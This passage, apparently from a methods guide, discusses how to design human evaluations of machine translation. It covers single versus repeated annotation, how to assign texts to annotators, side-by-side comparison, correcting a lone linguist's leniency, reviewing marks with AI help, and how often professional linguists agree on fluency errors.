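The supply of texts can also be limited. A company with only 50 customer letters in Finnish and a budget for 200 ratings might as well get four ratings for each letter. If it only wants to know how well its system handled those 50 letters, the item term disappears because the letters are no longer a sample of anything larger. More ratings can then reduce all the remaining uncertainty, provided they also come from more annotators.

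### A test with professional translators

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested these choices on nearly 140,000 ratings they collected from professional translators who regularly do MQM work. The translators rated 15 German and 13 Chinese versions of each of 181 English documents, including one human translation in each language. For each document, three annotators from a pool of seven judged all the German versions, and three from a pool of six judged all the Chinese versions.

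The researchers had three ratings for every item, so they could simulate many smaller studies by keeping only some of the ratings. They measured how often two studies with the same design agreed. Suppose system A is significantly better than B in the first study, and C is significantly better than D. The second study confirms the first if it also ranks A above B and C above D, by any margin. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs of studies in which the second confirms every significant difference found in the first.

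This test is strict, since a single reversal counts as a failure. The researchers wanted that because many of the systems differed so much that almost any design would rank them correctly, and ordinary correlations mostly reflected these easy cases. However, a study that finds no significant differences passes automatically because it has nothing to confirm. This probably had little effect here, since almost every simulated study found some significant differences, and about a dozen other measures of stability led to the same conclusions.

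In both languages, single annotation was consistently more stable than double annotation of half as many documents. The researchers drew new documents for each simulated study in this comparison. Otherwise, two double-annotated studies would often have contained the same ratings of the same documents, and would have agreed for that reason alone.

How the organisers assigned texts to annotators also had a large effect on stability. For English–German, stability was about twice as high when the same annotator judged all the systems' versions of a document as when the organisers assigned versions at random. The gain was also large for English–Chinese. Random assignment can give one system more than its share of lenient annotators. Suppose Anna scores the same texts one point higher than Ben. If she judges 60% of system P's texts and 40% of system Q's, and Ben judges the rest, P's average will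 be 0.2 points higher than Q's even if the two systems are equally good.

Riley and colleagues also tried giving each annotator equal numbers of texts from every system, but from different documents. That removes the advantage that P got from Anna, but it doesn't help if Ben is strict only about advertisements and happens to get P's advertisements and Q's news reports. This method was more stable than random assignment but generally less stable than keeping all versions of a document together.

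Giving one annotator every version of a text conflicts with having annotators judge fluency before they see the source. After reading one version of the museum notice, an annotator knows what the others are supposed to mean. A study can avoid this by using different people to judge fluency and content. Each fluency annotator then gets one version of each text, with equal numbers from every system. This design gives up some stability to keep fluency judgements independent of the source. Riley and colleagues had no reason to test it because they used MQM, where annotators see the source from the start.

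### How evenly to share the work

On many annotation platforms, fast workers can take as many texts as they like, which can leave the work unevenly divided. Under the variance formula, an uneven split makes a team effectively smaller. If five annotators each do a fifth of the work, the annotator term is A/5. If one does 60% and the others do 10% each, it is A × (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.4A, the same as for two and a half annotators with equal shares.

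Riley and colleagues' results only partly fit this. Rankings were more stable for English–German when the work was divided evenly, but for English–Chinese they were more stable when it was divided very unevenly. In the most uneven English–Chinese studies, two of the six annotators did nearly all the work, each judging half of the documents.

The researchers attribute the English–Chinese result to an unusual pattern of agreement. Over all the documents two annotators shared, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between their rankings of the systems was 0.85 for English–Chinese and 0.69 for English–German. For single documents, it was lower for English–Chinese (0.29) than for English–German (0.40). The English–Chinese annotators therefore ranked the systems similarly if they saw enough documents, but rankings based on only a few documents from each annotator were erratic.

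The small pool of annotators may also have contributed. Only three people had judged each half of the English–Chinese documents, so two very uneven studies would pick the same pair of annotators about one time in nine, and their results would then be almost identical. Riley and colleagues recommend dividing the work evenly, with clear guidelines and training to reduce noise. That is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from one of their two language pairs and does not show what to do when only one person can judge part of the material.

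The researchers describe several other limits. They had at most three ratings per translation, small pools of annotators and only two language pairs. All their annotators were experienced, so the advice may not apply to beginners, whose ratings could be noisier. The study also concerns how systems rank, not how good any one system is. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because if all the annotators share an unreasonable dislike of free translations, every repetition of the study will favour literal ones.

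### Showing two outputs side by side

Riley and colleagues' annotators judged all the versions of a document but saw only one at a time. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing professional translators two at once. They used news translations by ten systems in each of two language pairs, and paired systems of similar quality. The same three annotators judged each translation in three ways: marking errors under MQM with one translation on the screen, doing the same with two side by side, and choosing the better of the two on a five-point scale without marking errors.

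| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Preference, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

The alphas measure agreement about which translation was better, and they remained low with all three methods. Consistency improved more. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it in the same place in both translations 27% of the time with one translation on screen and 68% of the time with two. For English–German, the figure rose from 45% to 79%. This matters for a ranking because an annotator who marks an error in one translation and overlooks it in the other makes one system look better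 on an error that both systems made.

The side-by-side layout may not explain the whole rise in consistency. The translators did the ordinary MQM work in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024, when they had more experience and had already seen the texts. Consistency also rose for pairs of translations that never appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations made the annotators more alert to errors in general, but practice could have had the same effect.

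The layout also changed what the annotators marked. In the Chinese–English texts, the total number of errors fell from 13,275 to 9,779, while major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027, so error counts from the two layouts aren't comparable. Song and colleagues conclude that side-by-side annotation doesn't alter the systems' absolute scores, partly because one system got nearly the same score in two different pairings. But they had standardised the scores, which would hide any general shift between the layouts.

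An annotator can give preferences on 250 translations in the time it takes to mark errors in 100 with MQM, so preferences can cover more texts. Preferences and ordinary MQM favoured the same system in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, both forms of MQM showed a significant difference, while preferences slightly favoured the other system.

A system's preference score depends heavily on the system it is compared with. On the English–German preference scale, where lower is better, Lan-BridgeMT scored 0.22 and ONLINE-W scored 0.33. Under MQM, ONLINE-W was one of the best systems and Lan-BridgeMT one of the worst. Lan-BridgeMT got the better preference score because it had been paired with an even weaker system. To rank ten systems by preference, an organiser would need annotators to compare many more pairs, up to 45 for each source text. Preferences are therefore most useful when a developer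 has two candidates, such as an old and a new version of the same system.

### Rankings and absolute scores

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that single annotation is best for a related problem with yes-or-no labels. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two programs is right more often when detecting unfaithful summaries. Annotators label each summary as faithful or unfaithful, and each label is more likely to be right than wrong. With a sufficiently large budget, the developer is more likely to identify the better program with one label per summary than with majority votes on fewer summaries. The proof doesn't cover small budgets, but a numerical check of nearly five billion combinations of settings, including some with very small budgets, found no convincing exception.

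A simplified version of the argument compares two ways of using three labels. If the developer puts all three on one summary and takes the majority, that label becomes more accurate and the expected gap between the programs widens by a factor of at most 1.5. If the developer labels three summaries once each, the gap stays the same but the noise in the average falls by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a greater improvement.

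It is easier to find the better of two programs than to measure how good it is. If the labels are right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the programs' errors, a program with a true accuracy of 90% will appear right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and one with a true accuracy of 85% will appear right 71% of the time. The order is correct, but both figures are much too low. Collecting more single labels would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them. With majority votes from three annotators, the first program would get 82%, which is closer to its true accuracy.

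Dorner and Hardt accordingly make exceptions for studies that need an exact accuracy figure, for texts that are expensive to obtain, and for cases where the annotators' mistakes favour the worse program. This last problem could arise if one detector had been trained on the same annotators' earlier labels and copied their errors. They also advise collecting several labels per item for a small first sample, much as in a calibration round, to improve the instructions before the main work starts.

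Random noise doesn't bias an average on a rating scale, however, so single annotation remains the best choice even for an absolute figure. Leniency can bias the average because it no longer cancels out. If a hospital requires an average of at least 8 out of 10, a lenient team could approve a system that a strict team would reject. Such a study needs more annotators in total, but each text still needs only one.

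### The quality of a single text

An agency deciding whether to publish a particular translation gains nothing from ratings of other translations. With the variances used above, only 40% of the variation in single ratings reflects real differences between texts (4 / (4 + 6)). The share rises to 73% with four ratings per text and 90% with fourteen.

Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, which found that a translation needed at least 15 crowdworker ratings to get a reliable score. Fewer professional ratings may be enough if they are less noisy, but the low agreement Riley and colleagues found on single documents suggests that one or two are too few. The same applies to testing whether an automatic measure can tell good sentences from bad ones, which requires reliable scores for individual sentences.

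### The spread of opinion

Some studies are designed to measure how opinions are divided. If 70% of readers find a chatbot's answer offensive and 30% don't, a developer may want a model that predicts this split. A study that collects one rating per answer can't show the split for any answer, however many answers it covers.

*Forest vs Tree* compares the two aims in a simulation based on five sets of human labels for social media posts and chatbot conversations. For each simulated text, it draws K human answers from a distribution of opinions and K answers from each of two models, one that matches human opinion and one that matches it slightly less well. The researchers then look for the smallest total number of ratings that reveals which model is better, and for the best K at that total.

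For toxic comments, comparing only the most common answers took 2,500 ratings, and one rating per comment worked best. Comparing the full split of opinion took only 1,000 ratings, and 120 per comment worked best. The results for offensive posts and chatbot safety were similar. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) studied models that predict numerical ratings and also found that extra ratings per item often mattered more than extra items.

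A thousand ratings at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments, which is too few for choosing a model. Eight are enough in the simulation because the worse model is slightly off on every text, whereas real systems often do well on most texts and fail badly on a few. The models also give more answers as K rises, so some of the benefit comes from extra model output rather than extra human ratings. The results also depend on the statistical method. For the same measure of the split, the number of ratings per item that gave the narrowest confidence intervals ranged from one to eight across the five datasets.

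The same group then studied the effect of having the same people rate many items, in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). They used safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, all by the same 123 people. In one simulation, they drew a group of people and kept each person's ratings together across conversations. In the other, they drew new people for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than a few. Keeping the ratings together made differences between models harder to establish. When they compared the split of opinion, the best number of annotators per conversation rose from 40 to 100, the highest number they tried.

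The variance formula explains much of the apparent conflict between their recommendation to consider more annotators per item and that of Riley and colleagues. In the safety simulation, everyone in the group rates every conversation, so the number of annotators per conversation, K, is also the size of the team. Raising K is therefore the only way to reduce the annotator term. In a study with single annotation, ten linguists can each judge a tenth of the texts, so the team can be large while K stays at 1.

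The toxicity data, in which the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, support this explanation. Accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed to compare the most common answers from 500 to 2,500, but one rating per comment was still best. For comparing how the answers were split, the best number of ratings per comment rose from 9 to 20. None of these people were rating as linguists, and offensiveness probably divides readers more than grammar does. But the warning about significance tests applies to professionals too, because a test that treats 2,000 ratings by five linguists as 2,000 independent opinions will overstate the certainty of its result.

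Cheap extra annotators don't necessarily help. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 language models to label pairs of sentences that many people had already labelled. Depending on the task, the models' combined answers matched the distribution of human labels only about as well as two to four randomly chosen human labels would. The models made many of the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. Linguists from the same agency with the same training could have a similar problem, though probably to a lesser degree.

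### Giving some texts more annotators than others

The number of annotators doesn't have to be the same for every text. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) studied how much each extra opinion adds, using three collections of conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each remark. They used a model to predict one person's label when it had neither, one or both of the other labels. In IEMOCAP, one of the collections, adding one label multiplied the probability the model gave the correct answer by about 1.8 on average, and adding the second multiplied it by a further 1.25. In another, EmoWOZ, the factors were only 1.2 and 1.07.

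The second extra label therefore added much less than the first in every collection. Wen and colleagues also tried to allocate a limited number of labels where they would most help predict how people would label the next remark. This worked better than dividing the labels equally in two of the collections but not in EmoWOZ, where the model couldn't predict which remarks needed more labels. The study measured how well a model predicts opinions about emotion, so it offers little guidance on ranking translation systems.

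Assigning more linguists to some texts than to others is most useful when decisions will depend on the ratings of particular texts. A developer could have one linguist judge most of a test set and three judge the safety instructions it is about to publish.

If organisers request a second rating only for texts with low scores and average the two, the system's overall score will tend to go up. Some of those texts scored low by chance, and their second ratings will tend to be higher, but texts that scored too high by chance get no such correction. Organisers can avoid this by choosing which texts to rate twice before anyone has rated them, or by using only the first scores to compare systems.

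## When one linguist covers a costly subset

Single annotation works well when ten linguists share the texts, because strict and lenient annotators partly offset each other. This can't happen when part of a study is so costly that only one person covers it. A developer may find a dozen linguists for German but only one for Faroese, find only one translator who can follow cardiology reports, or be able to pay only one person to read a set of 80-page contracts.

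Suppose a developer tests its translation systems in Swedish and Finnish on a scale from 1 to 5. A team judges the 400 Swedish texts, which average 3.8. One linguist, Elina, judges all 400 Finnish texts, which average 3.4. Her average has three parts:

average score = quality of the texts + Elina's leniency + noise

Scoring more Finnish texts would reduce the noise, but we still couldn't tell from the linguist's scores alone whether the texts differ in quality or she is simply a harsher or more lenient rater. The variance formula for average scores divides the annotator term by the number of annotators, so with only one Finnish annotator that term stays at its full size. Standardising her scores against her own ratings would remove the effect of her severity, but also any real difference in quality.

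Comparisons between systems within the Finnish subset can still be valid if Elina judges both system P's and system Q's translations of the same texts, as Freitag and colleagues recommend, because her leniency then cancels out. But if she dislikes free translations, no colleague with other tastes will balance her scores for the system that produces them. And if she judges all of P's texts in March and all of Q's in May, a change in her standards will look like a difference between the systems.

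The size of a gap is also harder to compare across languages than its direction. P may beat Q by 0.6 points in Swedish and 0.2 in Finnish only because Elina uses less of the scale.

MQM has the same problem even though it counts errors. Riley and colleagues found that two professional translators who had marked the same English–Chinese texts produced clearly different distributions of scores. After reading the annotations, they suspected that one translator often marked an error as minor when the other marked it as major. Under the usual weights, twenty minor errors add up to 20 points, but the total is 40 if an annotator calls five of them major.

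### How much one person can change the result

*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) used machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts from English into Italian and Dutch. For each language, six professional editors had separately corrected the translations. The study treated every corrected stretch of text as an error.

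The Italian editors changed between 6% and 22% of the text, and the Dutch editors between 7% and 34%. A study with one editor per language could have found three times as many errors in Italian as in Dutch (22% against 7%), or more than five times as many in Dutch as in Italian (34% against 6%).

Corrections probably exaggerate the differences between annotators, because editors also change acceptable phrases to suit their taste. One English sentence asked why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps, and the Italian version had them making an extra jump. One editor changed only that phrase, while another rewrote almost the whole sentence, which an MQM annotator would have had less freedom to do.

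The study's main purpose was to test programs that detect translation errors. When the researchers scored these programs against one editor's corrections, the confidence intervals of the best detectors largely overlapped, so another editor could have produced a different winner. In Dutch, for example, they compared XCOMET-XL, a model trained on human annotations, with a method that measures the translation model's own uncertainty. They used F1, which combines the share of flagged text that is wrong with the share of errors found. XCOMET-XL scored higher than the other method against one editor's corrections (0.27 to 0.21) but lower against another's (0.39 to 0.53).

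The second editor had changed 34% of the text. A detector that flags few words misses most of those changes, whereas one that flagged every word would have scored 0.51. The broad order of the detectors was fairly stable, so the choice of editor matters most when detectors are close in quality. Sarti and colleagues recommend using several people's annotations. This is compatible with Dorner and Hardt's proof that single labels are the best way to choose between two programs, because the proof concerns how to spread labels over texts, whereas here one person's habits affect every label.

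### Two multilingual studies

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) studied how EuroLLM, a small multilingual language model, comes to represent the same concept in different languages. They had the model translate single nouns at 26 stages of its training while replacing part of its internal activity. Three native speakers, one each for English, Chinese and Russian, then sorted the outputs into categories such as synonym, wrong grammatical form, too general, too specific, untranslated and simply wrong.

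To check their agreement, all three annotators labelled the same 120 English outputs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.63. The sample excluded exact matches, which a program had labelled, and included only 20 outputs that were simply wrong, although these were the most common kind and usually the easiest to recognise. The annotators therefore faced a harder mixture than in their ordinary work.

The result suggests that the annotators understood the labels in much the same way, but it is weaker evidence of how the Russian speaker applied them to Russian. The researchers found that wrong grammatical forms made up a larger share of the errors in Russian, and they attribute this to the language's complex word forms. That is plausible, but the Russian annotator may also have chosen this label more readily than the other annotators did. The shared English sample could hardly have revealed such a tendency,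 because English nouns have so few forms. Having a second Russian speaker label 50 Russian outputs would have provided more direct evidence. The Russian results also cover only 111 of the 256 concepts, so the choice of words could account for part of the difference between languages.

The study's findings about changes during training are safer, because the same person labelled the early and late outputs in each language. These findings still depend on that person's standards staying the same.

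*Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)* (Sinha, Gamba et al., 2025) contains more than 7,000 answers by language models to questions about research papers, with 100 questions in each of nine languages. Native speakers with a background in language technology wrote the questions and later judged the answers for factual errors and fluency. Each answer received one judgement, from the person who wrote the question. Italian, Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu had only one annotator each.

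This arrangement saves time because the judge has already studied the paper and knows the question's intended meaning. But someone who misunderstood the paper may repeat the mistake in both the question and the judgement, and nobody else checks either. Even the three English annotators shared no items, so one who found more factual errors than the others may have been stricter or may have written harder questions.

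The answers in Italian were mostly fluent and correct. The main problem was poor fluency in Gujarati and Telugu, and factual errors in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Bengali. Sinha and colleagues conclude that hallucinations, which they define as fluent but false answers, probably have different causes in different languages. That may be so, but the annotators, the questions and most of the models also differed by language. They acknowledge the problem with the questions and found a small-to-medium association between question type and hallucination.

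One model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered in French, Italian and Telugu. Comparing only its answers across these languages would remove the differences between models but not between annotators. Comparisons between models within one language are more trustworthy because the models answered questions from the same pool and, in the five languages with one annotator, the same person judged all the answers.

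### What a partial check can establish

The most direct remedy is for a second linguist to score part of the subset without seeing the first linguist's scores. Suppose Anna belongs to the Swedish team, scores about as strictly as its average member, and also reads Finnish. She scores 50 of Elina's texts, chosen at random. If the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average difference has a standard error of 1/√50, or 0.14, and a 95% margin of

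1.96 × 0.14 ≈ ±0.28 points

If Anna's scores are 0.3 points higher on average, Elina is probably between 0.02 and 0.58 points stricter. Adding 0.3 to the Finnish average raises it to 3.7 and narrows the gap with Swedish from 0.4 points to 0.1. If scores within each language also have a standard deviation of 1, the margin for the corrected gap is about ±0.31, so the developer can't tell which language the systems write better. Without the check, the 0.4-point gap would have looked conclusive, with an apparent margin of only ±0.14.

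Scoring thousands more Finnish texts would barely narrow the corrected margin, because most of it comes from the 50 shared texts. Halving the ±0.28 would take 200 shared texts. The correction also assumes that Anna is equally strict in both languages, which can't be tested with these scores. That assumption is easier to accept when the costly subset is medical texts or long documents in a language the whole team already judges.

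If a second Finnish linguist has time for half the work, the developer can divide the texts between the two at random, giving all versions of a text to the same person. The difference between their average scores then estimates how much more lenient one is than the other, to within about ±0.20, with no extra judgements. But the developer learns nothing about which texts they would disagree on, since they never judge the same one.

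Checks of yes-or-no labels need a different calculation. Suppose Anna rechecks 30 of Elina's verdicts on whether a text is faithful and agrees with all of them. If they disagree about a proportion p of all texts, the chance of seeing no disagreement in 30 is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. Perfect agreement on 30 texts is therefore compatible with disagreement on 38 of the 400. Dividing 3 by the number of texts checked gives roughly the same upper limit, so ruling out a rate above 2% takes about 150 texts with no disagreements.

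A random sample may also miss the texts that matter most. If 3% of the texts contain a serious error, there is a 40% chance that a sample of 30 includes none of them. It is better to recheck some texts that Elina flagged and some that she passed, and to report the two groups separately. Leniency should still be estimated from a random sample, because texts with low first scores tend to score higher on a second reading.

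### Repeating the work or reviewing it

A second linguist isn't always available, and the alternatives answer different questions. The table assumes a subset of 400 texts.

| Remedy | Extra work | Evidence gained | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second linguist scores a sample | 50 judgements | Relative leniency and points of disagreement | Which linguist is right |
| Same linguist rescores a sample later | 50 judgements | Consistency and drift | Leniency |
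| Same linguist reviews the existing marks | Up to 400 reviews | Errors missed the first time | Leniency and gaps in knowledge |
| Second linguist reviews the existing marks | Up to 400 reviews | Missed errors and disputed marks | What the reviewer would have marked unaided |

Rescoring is easy to arrange, but it is most informative when the result is bad, because a consistent annotator may still be consistently strict. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), about 30% of the annotators repeated their work after two months. With ordinary ESA, a person's first and second scores had a correlation of only 0.22, compared with 0.38 between different people. So few people repeated the task that the first figure may be lower only by chance. But if Elina's scores correlated that weakly with her own earlier ones, she would need to settle on clearer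 standards before anyone could usefully correct her leniency.

Reviewing existing marks mostly helps find missed errors. For *MQM Re-Annotation*, professional translators worked on news translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation. Three of them had marked errors in each segment. One then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. Two of the three also reviewed marks from automatic systems. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and they didn't know where the existing ones came from.

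| Share of existing marks, Chinese–English / English–German | Own marks | Another translator's | A program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81% / 83% | 62% / 67% | 48% / 48% |
| Changed | 8% / 6% | 13% / 12% | 23% / 28% |
| Deleted | 11% / 10% | 25% / 21% | 29% / 25% |
| New marks added | 30% / 41% | 59% / 55% | 174% / 202% |

Translators who reviewed their own annotations deleted about a tenth of their marks but added three or four times as many as they deleted. An experienced annotator evidently misses a lot the first time. When another translator did the review, the number of marks rose by about a third, so a developer who pays for a review only in Finnish will make the Finnish look worse than the unreviewed subsets.

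To test whether the reviews improved the marks, the researchers compared the marks with those of an uninvolved translator. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives half credit when two people mark the same text but disagree about severity. For Chinese–English, average overlap with the uninvolved translator's initial marks rose from 0.31 to 0.33 after translators reviewed their own marks, and to 0.35 after they reviewed someone else's. For English–German, it rose from 0.34 to 0.36 with either kind of review. When both sets of marks had been reviewed, the figures were 0.37 and 0.39.

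Translators also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, when both translators' annotations had been reviewed. Agreement rose from 53% to 57% for Chinese–English and from 57% to 65% for English–German. People who mark more text will overlap more by chance, but the better agreement on ranking suggests that the reviews found real errors. The gains are still modest for a step that can nearly double the work.

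The researchers also planted false marks in one document per language pair. In each segment, they labelled one or two random words as a major error, avoiding anything the three translators had marked. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. Half the reviewers kept at most about 9% for Chinese–English and 14% for English–German, but one English–German translator kept 79%.

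In a large team, one such reviewer does limited damage. But if that person is the only linguist for a language, they will confirm almost anything already on the screen. Whoever commissions the work should therefore test the linguist on a few planted marks before relying on this method.

### Starting from a program's marks

When only one linguist is available, a program can mark the errors first for the linguist to review. The translators in *MQM Re-Annotation* took 12% less time to review automatic marks than to annotate from scratch for Chinese–English, and 2% less for English–German. Their reviewed marks also agreed better with human-reviewed annotations in almost every comparison. All the translators did MQM work regularly and both programs were reasonably good, so the benefit might not hold for less experienced people or weaker programs.

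Zouhar and colleagues tried the same idea with ESA. GEMBA, a program based on GPT-4, marked likely errors in English–German translations, and professional translators edited the marks before scoring each segment.

| | ESA unaided | ESA with GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between different annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
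| Correlation with own scores two months later | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The higher agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it seems, since both groups of assisted annotators started from the same marks and could have agreed because GEMBA drew their attention to the same words. The re-annotation study guarded against this by giving each translator marks from a different program. With assistance, the average score also fell by 5 points, perhaps because highlighted errors made annotators notice a translation's flaws. If Elina used the program and the Swedish team didn't, that alone could produce a gap between the two languages' scores.

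The two studies also differ in how much people added to the program's marks. GEMBA had marked 1.51 errors per segment for the ESA annotators, who ended with 1.63. The MQM translators added about two new marks for every one they received. These translators were used to marking far more errors than the programs did, while ESA annotators working unaided marked far fewer than the program. A program probably has more influence on annotators who would otherwise mark few errors.

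Zouhar and colleagues tested for blind trust by damaging some translations and leaving the damage unhighlighted. Assisted annotators marked it 71% of the time and unaided ones 56%, so the missing highlights didn't make them less watchful. However, assisted annotators scored the undamaged version higher only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unaided annotators. The number of edits stayed steady throughout the task, which suggests that people didn't become more trusting.

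In the 24% of segments where GEMBA marked no errors, annotators usually added none either. The researchers estimate that skipping these segments would save nearly a quarter of the budget and change the order of only one pair of systems. But annotators may have accepted these segments partly because they had no marks. Annotators overlooked 29% of the unhighlighted damage, so a developer should still have someone check a sample of the skipped segments unaided.

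The most serious risk is that the program's suggestions distort comparisons within the subset, which Elina's leniency alone wouldn't do. GEMBA, which uses GPT-4, ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, and so did the assisted annotators. Zouhar and colleagues consider this a sign of bias. The program should therefore use a model from a different family than the systems being tested. It is even safer if the linguist marks each text before seeing the program's suggestions and the software saves both versions. This no longer saves time, but it shows how much the suggestions changed the result.

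### Using models to find a faulty round

A program can also check annotations after the linguist has finished. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Apple's researchers collected two rounds of MQM annotations for each of 70 language pairs. For English–Hindi and English–Thai, the two rounds agreed at or below chance level. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much better with one round than with the other, so the researchers suspected a fault in the round with lower agreement.

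The Thai work covered 100 segments and involved only three annotators across both rounds, so one person's habits could have shaped much of a round. But the pattern is only a guide to which texts need checking. In the Egyptian Arabic translations, the models, rather than the annotators, failed to apply the rule about the wrong language variety. A round may also match a model too well because an annotator secretly used one. Zouhar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, who found that up to 46% of crowdworkers had used language models for a summarisation task. Someone who knows the language therefore has to read the disputed texts before the organisers discard anything.

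With only one round, there is no second set of human marks to compare. Organisers can still compare a linguist's batches by checking how closely two or three unrelated models agree with the marks in each. If every model's agreement with Elina drops sharply in the fourth week, she may have become tired or changed how she reads a rule, or the texts may have become harder. Low agreement throughout the Finnish work is more difficult to interpret, because the models may be poor judges of Finnish.

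### What a study should disclose

Readers can allow for these problems only if they know who judged what. Belz and Thomson (2025), in *HEDS 3.0*, offer a standard datasheet for human evaluations, which researchers should ideally complete before the study begins. It covers the number of annotators, their expertise, training and pay, whether any of the researchers took part, and how the organisers checked the work. It has separate questions about agreement between annotators and about each annotator's agreement with their own earlier answers. Researchers who didn't measure one of these must say so.

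The datasheet asks for the total number of annotators but has no specific question about how they divided the subsets. "Twelve professional linguists" could describe a study in which eleven shared the German and one did all the Finnish. A study of this kind should therefore also report:

- the number of annotators and items for each language, domain or type of document, and whether anyone worked on more than one
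- whether annotators wrote the questions or other material they judged
- how many items a second person checked, how the organisers chose them, and whether that person could see the first marks
- the agreement and difference in leniency within each subset, with margins of error
- which program supplied any marks in advance, and whether it shares a model with a system under test
- the original scores alongside any corrected ones

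Three sentences would cover the essentials of the Finnish example: "One linguist judged all 400 Finnish texts. A member of the Swedish team independently rescored a random 50 of them and gave scores 0.3 points higher on average (95% margin of error ±0.28). We therefore compare systems within Finnish but do not rank Finnish against Swedish."

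## How reliably linguists judge fluency

In a test that covered 70 language pairs, two professional linguists agreed less often about grammar than about meaning. This is surprising, because fluency ought to be the easiest quality for them to judge. Checking a translated cardiology report may take medical knowledge, but any trained reader can see that "tickets … keeps" is wrong without looking anything up.

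### How often two linguists mark the same error

The test comes from Apple's *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (October 2026), which also measured how well people agreed with each other. It used WMT's 2025 ESA data, Apple's own MQM annotations in 70 language pairs, and WMT's 2023 data for English–German and Chinese–English, which has three rounds of MQM annotation. English segments in both MQM collections average about 140 words, so a small fault is easy to overlook.

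The researchers measured overlap with F1, which for two annotators is roughly twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number both made. Two marks match if they share at least one character. For a category such as grammar, both annotators must also have chosen that label. A stricter version counts matching characters instead of matching marks.

Suppose Anna and Ben mark the language of version B of the museum notice.

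| Anna | Ben |
|---|---|
| "occurs the closing" (awkward) | "occurs the closing of the museum" (grammar) |
| "to roof" (grammar) | no mark |
| no mark | "Tickets of the evening of Friday" (awkward) |
| "keeps" (grammar) | "keeps" (grammar) |

They each made three marks, and two match, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. Counting characters instead of marks lowers F1 to 0.46 because Ben's marks are longer. For grammar alone, they made two marks each and share one, so F1 is 0.50. For awkward phrasing, F1 is 0, although both objected to the opening of the notice.

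The professionals' agreement with each other was as follows.

| F1 between human annotators | WMT 2023 (MQM) | Apple's 70 pairs (MQM) | WMT 2025 (ESA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping mark | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 | – |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
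| Addition | 0.26 | 0.18 | – |
| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.18 | – |
| Awkward phrasing | 0.19 | 0.13 | – |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.10 | – |
| Spelling | 0.14 | 0.17 | – |
| Register | 0.00 | 0.05 | – |

A figure of 0.19 means that if two professionals each call ten phrases awkward, about two of those overlap. For mistranslations, nearly four would overlap. Agreement was especially low for language pairs that didn't include English, where the researchers suspect gaps in the annotators' expertise or training.

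Rare categories score low partly for arithmetical reasons. When one annotator labels a phrase as a grammar error and the other labels it as awkward phrasing, both categories lose a match, which lowers the score more in a category with few marks. F1 also doesn't correct for chance, so a label that covers half the marks on a page will produce some matches by luck. But rarity doesn't fully explain the low scores, because errors in dates and times were among the rarest in Apple's collection and still scored 0.25 and 0.22, more than twice as high as grammar. Those figures are based on few examples, but they make sense, because a date format is either right or wrong for the country and has its own label.

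Mistranslation may also lead the error counts partly because it is a broad label. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) had six annotators, two of them senior linguists, mark errors in translations between English and seven Arabic dialects. Under MQM, 60% of the 6,113 marks were mistranslations and only 31 concerned register. Annotators had been using "mistranslation" for errors that fitted no other category. When the team re-sorted the errors under a more linguistic scheme, 24% were uses of Standard Arabic or the wrong dialect.

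Despite the low figures, linguists don't mark language errors at random, and they evidently share some standards for small errors that the language models lack. On the 2023 data, one of the four models agreed with the annotators on mistranslation as well as they agreed with each other. On minor errors, though, the best model's agreement with the annotators was only 0.17, about half the agreement among the annotators. On punctuation it was 0.06, compared with 0.28 among the annotators.

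### Where the disagreements come from

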